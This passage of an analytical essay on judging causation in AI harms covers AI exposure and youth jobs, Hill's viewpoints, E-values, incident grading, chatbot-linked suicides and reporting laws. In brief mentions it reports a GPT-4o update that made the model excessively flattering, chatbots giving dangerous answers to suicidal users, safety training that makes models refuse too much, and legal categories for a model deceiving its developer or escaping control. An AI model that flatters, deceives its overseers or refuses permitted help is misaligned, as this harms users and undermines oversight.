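The two groups did not move in parallel before November 2022, so the comparison does not pass its most important test. In firms that ADP covered continuously from 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–19 and mid-2020. Office workers could often keep working through the pandemic, while many others lost their jobs. By November 2022 the exposed group was back at roughly its earlier relative position, and by June 2026 it had dropped another 17 points.

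Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the exposed jobs were only declining from a pandemic boom, they should have stopped falling behind once they returned to their pre-boom position. This is a good argument that the boom isn't the whole explanation.

The speed of the decline is less favourable to the AI explanation. The drop was 13 points from mid-2020 to November 2022, or about 5.4 points a year, and 17 points from then to June 2026, or about 4.7 points a year. At the earlier rate, the second drop would have been 19 points, slightly more than actually happened. On these figures, the exposed group did not start falling behind faster when ChatGPT arrived.

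That doesn't rule out AI, because a rebound may have ended in 2022 just as AI began to have an effect. But a slower change that began around 2020 and never stopped would also fit the data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list remote work and disrupted education as possible causes, alongside AI.

### Interest rates, taxes, outsourcing and education

Each row of the table shows how far young people's employment in the most exposed fifth fell behind that in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026, after adjusting for one or more possible causes. The estimates come from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, and the intervals are calculated from their standard errors.

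| Adjustment | Gap (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Interest rates seem to explain almost none of the gap. Construction is very sensitive to them and has little exposure to AI, so higher rates should have hurt many of the less exposed jobs and made the gap smaller. The measure of sensitivity is imperfect because it comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods. It could miss a software company that stopped hiring when investors cut its funding. But the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

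Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. A change to US tax law in 2022 also stopped companies from deducting the full cost of research, including software development, in the year they paid for it. Both could have reduced hiring of young programmers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore left out computer occupations, and the estimate hardly changed. They then left out technology firms, and it became only slightly smaller. This is fairly strong evidence that neither the technology cutbacks nor the tax change explains most of the gap.

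Outsourcing is harder to test directly. Jobs that people can't do from home, such as a receptionist's, are hard to move to another country, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at them separately. Young people's employment also grew more slowly in the more exposed of these occupations. This test is limited because few highly exposed jobs have to be done in person.

The same overlap makes remote work a serious alternative explanation to AI. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports that in France, too, the jobs best suited to remote work are the easiest to automate. An employer might avoid hiring juniors because AI can do their work, or because beginners are hard to train over video calls.

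Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online professional profiles and job adverts, found that the link between AI exposure and employment weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could to the ADP data and still found that AI exposure predicted a falling share of young people among new hires. They suspect differences between the data sets explain the conflicting results, but the question remains open.

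Adjusting for education halves the gap and leaves it compatible with zero, but this adjustment may not be appropriate. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, education is a confounder and the smaller estimate is better. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at university, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. Researchers who study farmer suicides face the same choice about adjusting for debt.

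The data can't settle this well, because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. Among occupations where most workers have degrees, employment of young people fell overall, with little difference by exposure. That is evidence for a problem specific to graduates. But among occupations with few graduates, the most exposed shrank while the least exposed grew, which a shortage of well-prepared graduates can't explain.

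### Hiring and headcount in France

In the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026), Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that since the end of 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. But they also report that fewer contracts are ending, and that total employment at firms that say they use AI intensively doesn't differ significantly from employment at other firms.

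These findings are compatible. A firm of 100 people that hires 20 and loses 18 in a year ends with 102. If it hires 14 and loses 12, it still ends with 102, and its existing staff may notice nothing, even though it hired six fewer applicants, a drop of 30%.

Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the fall in permanent contracts for people aged 21 to 29 at 75,000 a year. In the headline of *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes*, Rahmoune (2026) wrote that AI had "destroyed" 75,000 permanent jobs a year. Rahmoune counted every missing hire as a lost job, though some hires didn't happen because people stayed in jobs they would once have left, and attributed the whole fall to AI.

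The finding on headcount also has a weakness, because firms choose whether to use AI. If growing firms adopt it first, they could lose some jobs to AI and still look no worse than other firms, just as Bt seed could look better than it was if skilled farmers planted it first. By early 2026, two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI, according to Genre and Parpais of the Banque de France. As more firms adopt it, it will become harder to find similar firms that don't use it for comparison.

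In an American study that compared firms in this way, Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) looked at junior staff separately. According to AI World, they used records of 62 million workers at 285,000 firms and counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to integrate AI into its work. From early 2023, junior hiring slowed sharply at these firms while senior employment kept growing. But a firm that spends more on AI specialists may be moving money away from junior posts for several reasons, including a change of strategy that came before the AI.

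### Weaker evidence of an effect in Canada and Sweden

In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) of Statistics Canada found that employment generally grew from November 2022 to December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. Some of the trends had begun before AI was widely available. They couldn't tell whether more recent changes came from AI or from the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States.

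This conflicts less with the Stanford results than it seems to. In the ADP data, employment across all ages also grew in the most exposed fifth, by about 4%, compared with 6% overall. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large fall in their employment barely affects the total.

A later Statistics Canada study did look at young people, and MoneySense reported its main finding under the headline *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. *The Weakest Link*, a study of Canada's youth labour market, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring rather than to people losing or leaving jobs. That resembles the American pattern, but weak hiring is also expected in an ordinary slowdown, when employers stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone.

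The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations have had more trouble finding work relative to those in less exposed ones, while the rates at which people lose or leave jobs have stayed about equal. But the bank measures this change from 2019, so part of it may predate ChatGPT.

In Sweden, Magnus Lodefalk and colleagues found little evidence that AI had reduced the total number of jobs, ProMarket reports. They did find that it had slowed hiring of the youngest workers, especially in exposed occupations where many young women work. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) attributes the general fall in Swedish job adverts mainly to a weaker economy. Anyone who looked only at changes over time would have attributed that fall to AI as well.

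The studies measure different things:

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, US | More and less exposed occupations | Employment at ages 22–25 | 19% gap |
| Tucker, US | More and less exposed industries and states | Employment at ages 22–24 | 12% fall in the most exposed |
| Bergeaud and colleagues, France | More and less exposed occupations | Permanent hires of young people | Larger fall in the more exposed |
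| Bergeaud and colleagues, France | Intensive AI users and other firms | Total headcount | No significant difference |
| Mehdi and Frenette, Canada | More and less exposed occupations | Employment | General growth in both |
| Bank of Canada | More and less exposed workers | Chance of finding a job | Relative fall in the more exposed |

All of these results could be correct. AI may so far have reduced openings for beginners in some occupations without reducing total employment, and the effect may be larger in the United States than in Canada. But exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides AI. Most of the studies that find a gap share this problem, so their agreement doesn't remove it.

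### How many jobs a 19% gap represents

Of every 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25 in the ADP firms in November 2022, about 570 were in the more exposed occupations and 430 in the less exposed ones. By June 2026, the first group had shrunk by 11% to 507, and the second had grown by 10% to 473. The total had fallen by only 20, to 980, but the more exposed group was 120 short of the 627 it would have reached if it had also grown by 10%.

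Some of those 120 may not be missing. Suppose AI kept 50 young people out of exposed jobs and all of them took less exposed jobs instead. Without AI, there would have been 557 people in exposed jobs and 423 in less exposed jobs, so both groups would have shrunk by about 2%. AI would then have cut young people's employment in exposed jobs by 50/557, or 9%, without changing their total employment. The difference-in-differences estimate would still be 19%, because it counts each of the 50 people twice, once as a loss to the exposed group and once as a gain to the comparison group.

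Those 50 people could still be worse off. Someone who trained as an accountant and now works in a shop has a job, but perhaps with lower pay and worse prospects. The method can also underestimate the harm. If employers spent so much on AI that they hired fewer young people of every kind, both groups would shrink together and the method would show no effect.

Payroll records can't show how often either happens, because they leave out people the firms never hired. Researchers would have to follow young people from before their first job, including those who found work elsewhere or found none.

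## Weighing the evidence and reaching a verdict on an AI incident

Case reports, incident counts, surveys, trials and comparisons of exposed groups all leave gaps, but an evaluator who has all of them must still reach one judgement. Averaging the results won't work, because the studies measure different things and are prone to different errors.

### Hill's nine viewpoints

The best-known guide to such judgements is *The Environment and Disease* (1965) by Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician who had helped to show that smoking causes lung cancer. It lists nine "viewpoints" to consider before concluding that an association is causal. Hill admitted most of the weaknesses in the last column. The others come from *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020), which compares his list with newer methods.

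| Viewpoint | Question | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much higher is the rate among the exposed? | Weak associations can be causal too |
| Consistency | Do different researchers find it in different settings? | Repeating a study repeats its bias |
| Specificity | Is the harm limited to particular people and illnesses? | One cause can have many effects |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Hard to tell when an illness develops slowly |
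| Gradient | Does more exposure go with more harm? | A confounder can produce the same pattern |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Depends on what people know at the time |
| Coherence | Does it fit the other known facts about the illness? | Adds little |
| Experiment | Does removing the exposure reduce the harm? | Only occasionally possible |
| Analogy | Has something similar caused similar harm? | Adds little |

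Hill put the strength of the association first. Smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers, so any hidden cause would have had to be so closely tied to smoking that researchers should have found it. Smokers' death rate from coronary thrombosis was at most twice that of non-smokers, and he could easily think of other explanations for that difference, such as diet or lack of exercise. Diffuse harms usually show a similarly weak association with their suspected cause, so other explanations are easy to find.

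Hill was willing to reach a verdict on a single striking episode. Among about a thousand workers and pensioners of a Welsh nickel refinery, 16 died of lung cancer in ten years and 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses. At national rates, one death from lung cancer and less than one from nasal cancer would have been expected. The refinery had changed its processes in 1923, and nobody who joined after that year developed nasal cancer. Hill accepted this as proof of a grave hazard, although nobody had identified the chemical responsible. Investigators of suicides among chatbot users can't rely on such a stark excess, because suicide is far too common among people who have never used a chatbot.

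He illustrated his warning about consistency with an example. Suppose researchers ask patients awaiting ulcer or hernia surgery about recent crises at home. A man whose wife has just left him must still go to hospital at once with a perforated ulcer, but he may put off a hernia operation. The ulcer patients will therefore report more crises even if crises don't cause ulcers, and every repeat of the study will give the same result. The exposure scores that economists use for AI and jobs have a similar weakness, since most pick out the same office work.

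A gradient is also weaker evidence of harm than it looks. If lonelier people talk to a chatbot for longer, as may have happened in the MIT–OpenAI trial, heavier users will be lonelier even if the chatbot does them no harm.

Hill did not intend his viewpoints as a checklist, and counting how many a claim satisfies can mislead badly. The claim that chatbots cause suicides would satisfy plausibility, analogy with harmful human influence, and, in the publicised cases, temporality. But it would also satisfy all three if chatbots were harmless and desperate people turned to them. Failing on one viewpoint can also outweigh satisfying several. The claim that Bt cotton caused the rise in farmer suicides in Maharashtra had a plausible mechanism in debt, but most of the rise came before the seed was introduced. Hill wrote that no viewpoint was indispensable, but later writers usually make an exception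 for temporality, as *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity* does, because an effect can't come before its cause.

Hill wanted the nine viewpoints to help answer the question "is there any other way of explaining the set of facts before us".

### Studies that go wrong in different directions

One way to answer it is *triangulation*, which means combining several approaches whose main biases are unrelated (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017, *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*). Agreement is especially convincing when the biases should push the results in opposite directions. If one study can only overstate a relative risk and finds 1.3, while another can only understate it and finds 1.2, the true relative risk should lie between 1.2 and 1.3, apart from chance error.

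*Occupational differences in COVID-19 incidence, severity, and mortality in the United Kingdom* explains that triangulation looks for studies that one might expect to disagree, whereas a systematic review pools similar studies to get a more precise estimate. If lonely people were already more likely to use chatbots, pooling ten surveys that share this bias would give a precise but wrong estimate of how chatbots affect loneliness.

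In the two studies of depression by Perlis and colleagues, confounding probably inflated the one-point gap found in the survey. The follow-up found a difference of 0.18 points in AI's favour, but dropouts may have hidden harm. If these were the main biases, the average effect would lie between a very small improvement and a one-point worsening. This range is rough because the studies defined heavy use differently.

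When the results conflict, Lawlor and colleagues suggest using the known biases to decide what to study next. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* advises researchers to choose the set of designs in advance. Otherwise, someone can pick three finished studies that agree and present them as triangulation.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

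Another approach is to ask how large an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain a result away. The *E-value*, which *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* credits to VanderWeele and Ding, answers this for a relative risk above 1:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For RR = 1.5 it is

1.5 + √(1.5 × 0.5) = 1.5 + 0.87 = 2.37

A confounder could account for the whole association if it were 2.37 times as common among the exposed and also multiplied the risk of harm by 2.37. If one figure were lower, the other would have to be higher.

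The formula comes from a limit on what confounding can do. A confounder that is *a* times as common among the exposed, and multiplies the risk by *b*, can create a relative risk of at most

*ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1)

Setting *a* and *b* both equal to E and solving for E gives the E-value.

| Observed relative risk | E-value |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.43 |
| 1.2 | 1.69 |
| 1.5 | 2.37 |
| 2 | 3.41 |
| 10 | 19.5 |

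The last row quantifies Hill's argument about smoking. It would be hard to overlook a habit or gene that was nearly 20 times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers and also made lung cancer nearly 20 times as likely.

Daily AI use had a relative risk of about 1.2 for depression, which gives an E-value of 1.69. Loneliness might be strong enough to explain this association. In the imaginary survey of a companion app, 46% of users were lonely, compared with 24% of non-users. With those shares, loneliness would have to multiply the risk of depression by about 2.2 to produce a relative risk of 1.2. This exceeds the E-value because a confounder reaches the limit in the formula only if every exposed person has it. The E-value is therefore a minimum, and real confounders usually have to be stronger.

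*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends also calculating the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearer to 1. If the interval around 1.5 runs from 1.1 to 2.0, that E-value is only 1.43. Researchers should also name the confounders they have in mind and compare the E-value with the strength of known ones.

A high E-value does not protect against other errors, such as reverse causation. Users of the imaginary app were 1.9 times as likely as non-users to be lonely, which gives an E-value of 3.2, but the app had caused none of the loneliness. The association arose because lonely people had chosen the app.

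### From a raised rate to one person's death

*Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual for American judges, distinguishes *general causation*, whether something can cause a harm, from *specific causation*, whether it caused a particular person's harm. It describes the second question as beyond the limits of epidemiology, but judges still have to answer it.

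For a typical user who suffered the harm, the *probability of causation* is the attributable fraction among exposed people:

(RR − 1) / RR

At a relative risk of 1.1, about 9% of cases among exposed people are attributable to the exposure, and the share passes 50% when the relative risk passes 2. American civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so some have treated a relative risk above 2 as enough evidence of specific causation to put before a jury. A few have refused to make it a threshold. Green and colleagues quote one judge who saw it as something to weigh with the other evidence, not as a "password". According to Tortini's *The 4th Reference Manual’s Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* (2026), much of their chapter carries over into the manual's new edition.

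If the rule is applied strictly, a small change in relative risk can greatly change what a maker owes. Suppose 1,000 users of a product fall ill. At a relative risk of 2.1, the product caused about 520 of the cases, but its maker may have to pay for all 1,000. At 1.9, it caused about 470, and the maker may pay for none. Green and colleagues note that the judge Richard Posner and others have argued for damages in proportion to the probability that the product caused the illness. As of 2011, courts had not adopted this approach for toxic substances.

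The rule also uses an average, which may not fit the person in court. Green and colleagues cite an example where a relative risk of 1.5 combines a fivefold risk for a tenth of people with a risk of 1.1 for everyone else. The probability of causation is 80% in the first group and 9% in the second, but the average implies 33% for both. A teenager who confides in a chatbot every night may well face a different risk from an adult who uses it for recipes. Tortini, a lawyer's blog that defends the rule, replies that anyone who relies on such a subgroup should produce evidence for it, and that researchers can then measure the subgroup's relative risk. That is fair where data exist, but families suing a chatbot company can't run that study without the company's records.

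Ruling out other causes can raise the probability of causation. Suppose a genetic condition accounts for half of the ordinary cases of a disease, and an exposure has a relative risk of 1.5, so it adds 50 cases for every 100 ordinary ones. If a patient doesn't have the genetic condition, only 50 of the ordinary cases are comparable to his, and the probability rises from 33% (50 of 150) to 50% (50 of 100).

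Green and colleagues warn that this reasoning by elimination works only if the exposure can cause the disease and researchers know most of the competing causes. That limits what the Habib family's lawyers can conclude from a police investigation that found no family or emotional cause. Finding no other explanation makes the chatbot more likely to have contributed. How much more likely depends on how often such deaths remain unexplained when no chatbot was involved.

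A low relative risk doesn't rule out that a product caused harm. The formula that converts relative risk into a probability of causation counts only extra cases, so it misses people who would have been harmed anyway but were harmed sooner because of the exposure. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls it a common fallacy to treat the fraction of extra cases as the probability of causation. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean smoking case, treats the formula as giving a lower bound. On that reading, a relative risk below 2 doesn't settle whether the product caused the harm, and the other evidence becomes more important.

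### Six grades for a suspected side effect

Drug-safety staff routinely judge individual cases, usually without a relative risk. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which manages the WHO's global database of suspected side effects, use six categories, known as the WHO-UMC system.

| Category | What it roughly requires |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, nothing else explains the problem, and it fades when the patient stops the drug. If necessary, it returns when the patient restarts |
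| Probable | The timing fits, other explanations are unlikely, and the problem fades when the patient stops |
| Possible | The timing fits, but an illness or another drug could also explain the problem |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible |
| Conditional | A proper judgement needs more data, which staff are seeking or examining |
| Unassessable | The information is incomplete or contradictory, and nobody can complete it |

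The categories distinguish between chatbot cases that newspapers treat alike. The man who replaced his salt with bromide certainly had bromide poisoning, but ChatGPT's role is at most "possible", because his doctors never saw the conversation. A suicide can't meet the usual test for "certain" or "probable", which is whether the person improved after they stopped using the chatbot. Most of the deaths in the lawsuits would therefore be "possible" or, while the logs are under seal, "conditional".

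"Possible" is then too broad, because it covers both a passing mention of sadness and months of encouragement. Investigators could separately grade how dangerous the answers were and how likely they were to have contributed to the death. They could grade the danger from the transcript, even if the answers' contribution to the death remained uncertain.

The AI Incident Database has no such scale for causation. Its editors use a pass-or-fail but-for test to decide whether an allegation becomes an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on to the database that marks labels such as the technical cause of a failure as "known" or "potential", but nobody has applied it to every entry.

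Researchers who use the database then add their own tests. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) counts an event as AI harm only if the system's behaviour is directly linked to the harm. She leaves out harms that rarely appear as separate incidents, such as the effects of AI companions on human relationships. If each entry had a published grade for its evidence, readers could distinguish a crash recorded on video from a death for which nobody outside the court has seen the transcript. Editors could revise the grade when the transcript came out.

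### Testing the claim that chatbots raise youth suicide

An investigation of an AI incident, or of a claim based on many incidents, can follow seven steps:

1. State the claim, with its population, exposure, outcome and period.
2. Find the base rate.
3. List the rival causes.
4. Work out what each explanation predicts.
5. Check the model versions and the logs.
6. Grade the conclusion.
7. Name the observation that would change it.

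"Chatbots raise youth suicide" is too vague to test. A better version is that among Americans aged 15 to 24, confiding in a chatbot at least once a week raised the rate of death by suicide in 2025, compared with having no chatbot. The comparison needs to be stated because many of the families suing OpenAI argue that a safer chatbot would have saved their child, and that could be true even if chatbots on the whole prevented more suicides than they caused.

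The suicide rate among Americans of these ages is close to the 14 per 100,000 for the whole population, so about 6,000 of them die by suicide each year. If a third of young people confide in a chatbot and doing so raises their risk by 20%, about 2,250 of those 6,000 would have confided in one, and 1,875 of the 2,250 would have died anyway. The other 375 deaths would be terrible, but they would raise the national youth rate by only about 7%, and other changes could easily produce or hide a rise of that size.

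Several explanations could account for the reported cases, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Bad answers lead to deaths | Among equally distressed users, more die after bad answers than after good ones, and deaths fall when an update improves the answers |
| Dependence on chatbots leads to deaths | Heavy users die more often even when the answers are good |
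| Distressed young people turn to chatbots | Users die more often than non-users, but no more often than equally distressed non-users |
| Something else is raising youth suicide | The rate rises among non-users as well |
| Publicity leads families to search for chats | Reported cases rise, but the death rate doesn't |

All five hypotheses predict that some young people who die will have confided in a chatbot, so we can't use the cases in the lawsuits to tell which hypothesis is right, however many cases there are.

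Researchers could have tested the first explanation using the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, when ChatGPT began to handle such conversations much better, according to OpenAI's tests. If bad answers were causing many deaths, deaths among distressed ChatGPT users should have fallen that autumn relative to those among similar users of chatbots that had not improved, but nobody has published this comparison.

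Reaching a verdict on an AI incident would require exact records of who used which version. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) asks companies to keep logs of what a system did and to document how they built and changed it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Conversations two days apart could therefore come from systems that behaved differently under the same name. OpenAI was unsure of the cause but suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined badly.

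To investigate a single death, one would need the full conversation, the version of the system that produced each answer, whatever the system had stored about the user, and the *system prompt*, the company's standing instructions to its chatbot. Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident databases usually lack such sensitive material.

The claim then needs more than one grade. Transcripts establish that chatbots have given dangerous answers to suicidal users. It is possible that these answers contributed to particular deaths. For the effect on the youth suicide rate, the better scale is GRADE. Medical reviewers use it to rate the certainty of a whole body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. As Shimonovich and colleagues describe it, randomised trials start at high and other studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as bias or indirect evidence,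 and can raise it for large effects.

The evidence on chatbots and youth suicide gets a very low rating because the trials and surveys measured loneliness or depression, mostly in adults, and the reported deaths have no comparison group. This rating means the true effect could be quite different from any estimate so far, including an estimate of zero.

A study of people who tell a chatbot that they are suicidal could change this verdict. If their suicide rate is 180 per 100,000 a year, the illustrative figure used earlier, researchers would need to follow about 44,000 people who got bad answers and 44,000 similar people who got good ones to detect a 50% difference. If deaths were clearly more common among those who got bad answers, and the E-value exceeded the strength of any known confounder, the claim would deserve at least a moderate rating. Detecting a 20% difference would take about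 240,000 people in each group. If a study of that size found no difference, bad answers would be unlikely to explain a large share of deaths, though dependence still might.

### What companies have to report

The EU's AI Act counts indirect causes of harm. It defines a "serious incident", as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death, serious harm to health, or certain other harms, such as serious damage to property. Companies must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a death within ten days, and other harms within fifteen.

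Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. For a death, a suspicion is enough. Most general chatbots are not high-risk systems under the Act, but companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to track and report serious incidents.

The European Commission's draft guidance from September 2025 explains "indirectly" with cases in which a person acts on a system's output. If a system misreads a scan and a doctor therefore chooses the wrong treatment, the harm counts. By the same reasoning, a death could count if a chatbot had talked someone out of seeking help. It is less clear how long the causal chain can be, for instance when a user gradually loses touch with friends and dies a year later.

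California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers much less. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely

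Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with making a biological weapon. The single-incident requirement excludes nearly every diffuse harm, such as a thousand suicides spread over a year.

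A low standard of causation makes sense for reporting, because investigators need to hear about suspicious deaths before anyone knows the cause. But people are mistaken when they treat a report as a finding that the suspected cause was responsible.

Even complete reports would not give a rate, because the European definition leaves out near misses. A regulator would hear about a bad answer followed by a death but not about thousands of bad answers after which nobody died. The US aviation regulator is better placed to estimate how often aircraft hit wildlife, because it knows how many flights there are. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of these collisions are reported to it. For AI, Sidhu and colleagues list another unsolved problem, which is how to count incidents when one model's harm is spread over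 many people.

### Acting before the answer is known

Action can be justified even when certainty is very low. How much proof it requires depends on what people lose if the suspicion is wrong. *A path forward in the debate over health impacts* quotes Hill's view that scientists should judge the evidence without regard to the consequences, but that in real life "we shall have to consider what flows from that decision". Hill thought slight evidence could justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, while only very strong evidence could justify making people give up cigarettes or foods they enjoyed.

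A ban on confiding in chatbots would need good evidence, because it could do harm. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that confiding raises young people's risk of suicide by 20% and a one-in-three chance that it lowers the risk by 10%. A ban would prevent 375 deaths a year in the first case and cause about 207 in the second, based on the figures above. Weighted by their probabilities, that is about 75 deaths prevented and 69 caused each year, so the ban would achieve almost nothing on average. These probabilities are invented, but nobody has evidence that would rule them out.

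Improving the chatbot's answers to suicidal users looks much better on the same assumptions. It could prevent some of the 375 deaths, and the people the chatbot helps could keep using it. But safeguards can raise false alarms. Ezell and colleagues note that training a model to be harmless can make it refuse too much. A teenager it turns away may not tell anyone else, and if it alerts his parents by mistake, he may stop confiding in it.

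Waiting can also cause harm, which grows with the number of users. A risk that causes 10 deaths a year among a million users would cause 1,000 among 100 million. Because a company can remove a safeguard that proves unnecessary but can't undo deaths, it has good reason to first try measures that are easy to introduce and reverse, such as shorter sessions for minors, less flattering answers, or switching off the memory feature by default.

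Companies could also learn from these safeguards by introducing them for randomly chosen users a few months before everyone else. This would provide the kind of experiment that Hill considered the strongest support for a causal claim. Companies should decide in advance what they will measure and when they will drop a safeguard that doesn't work. Urgent fixes should still go to everyone at once.

### Collecting comparison data before everyone is exposed

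Plewis wrote that Bt cotton had been adopted so widely that researchers would never be able to study its effect on suicide in the depth the question deserved. He hoped they might still study genetically modified vegetables in that depth, if India allowed farmers to grow them.

Comparisons between exposed and unexposed people become less precise when almost everyone is exposed. In a study of a given size, precision depends on *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of people exposed. This is 0.25 when half are exposed and 0.038 when 96% are, as in Maharashtra by 2011, so researchers would need six and a half times as many farmers to get an equally precise answer. Even with a larger sample, the few farmers still planting ordinary seed would be no more typical.

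Americans took up chatbots even faster than Indian farmers took up Bt cotton, so comparing users with non-users is already becoming difficult. Researchers can still compare versions and features, because each new one starts with no users. Before a major release, a company could measure the well-being of a sample of users, hold the feature back from a random group, and keep a dated record of every change. Health surveys could include a question about chatbot use every year, and coroners could note it as routinely as they note alcohol.

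Privacy is the most serious objection. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that others may be able to identify users even when companies replace names with codes. The people who most need to talk could also be discouraged if they know that researchers might read the logs. But researchers could get much of the useful data without anyone reading a conversation. A company could grade the answers automatically and send only the grade, the version and the date to a secure research centre, which would match them to death records and publish totals. Reading full transcripts should require consent from the user or, after a death, from the family.

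Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies, which already store conversations and test new versions on some of their users. For a small developer, a long follow-up study could be a heavy burden and would include too few people to detect a rare harm. A duty that applied only above a certain number of users would avoid both problems.

Companies also have reasons to keep their records secret, since system prompts and version histories could help competitors, and evidence of harm could help plaintiffs. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems in other industries rarely succeed at both spreading safety lessons and holding companies to account, because the fear of penalties discourages honest reports. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. The American aviation regulator, for example, runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers. Confidential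 access for independent researchers would protect most trade secrets, but companies would still fear lawsuits, so they are unlikely to collect the most damaging comparisons unless a law requires them to.
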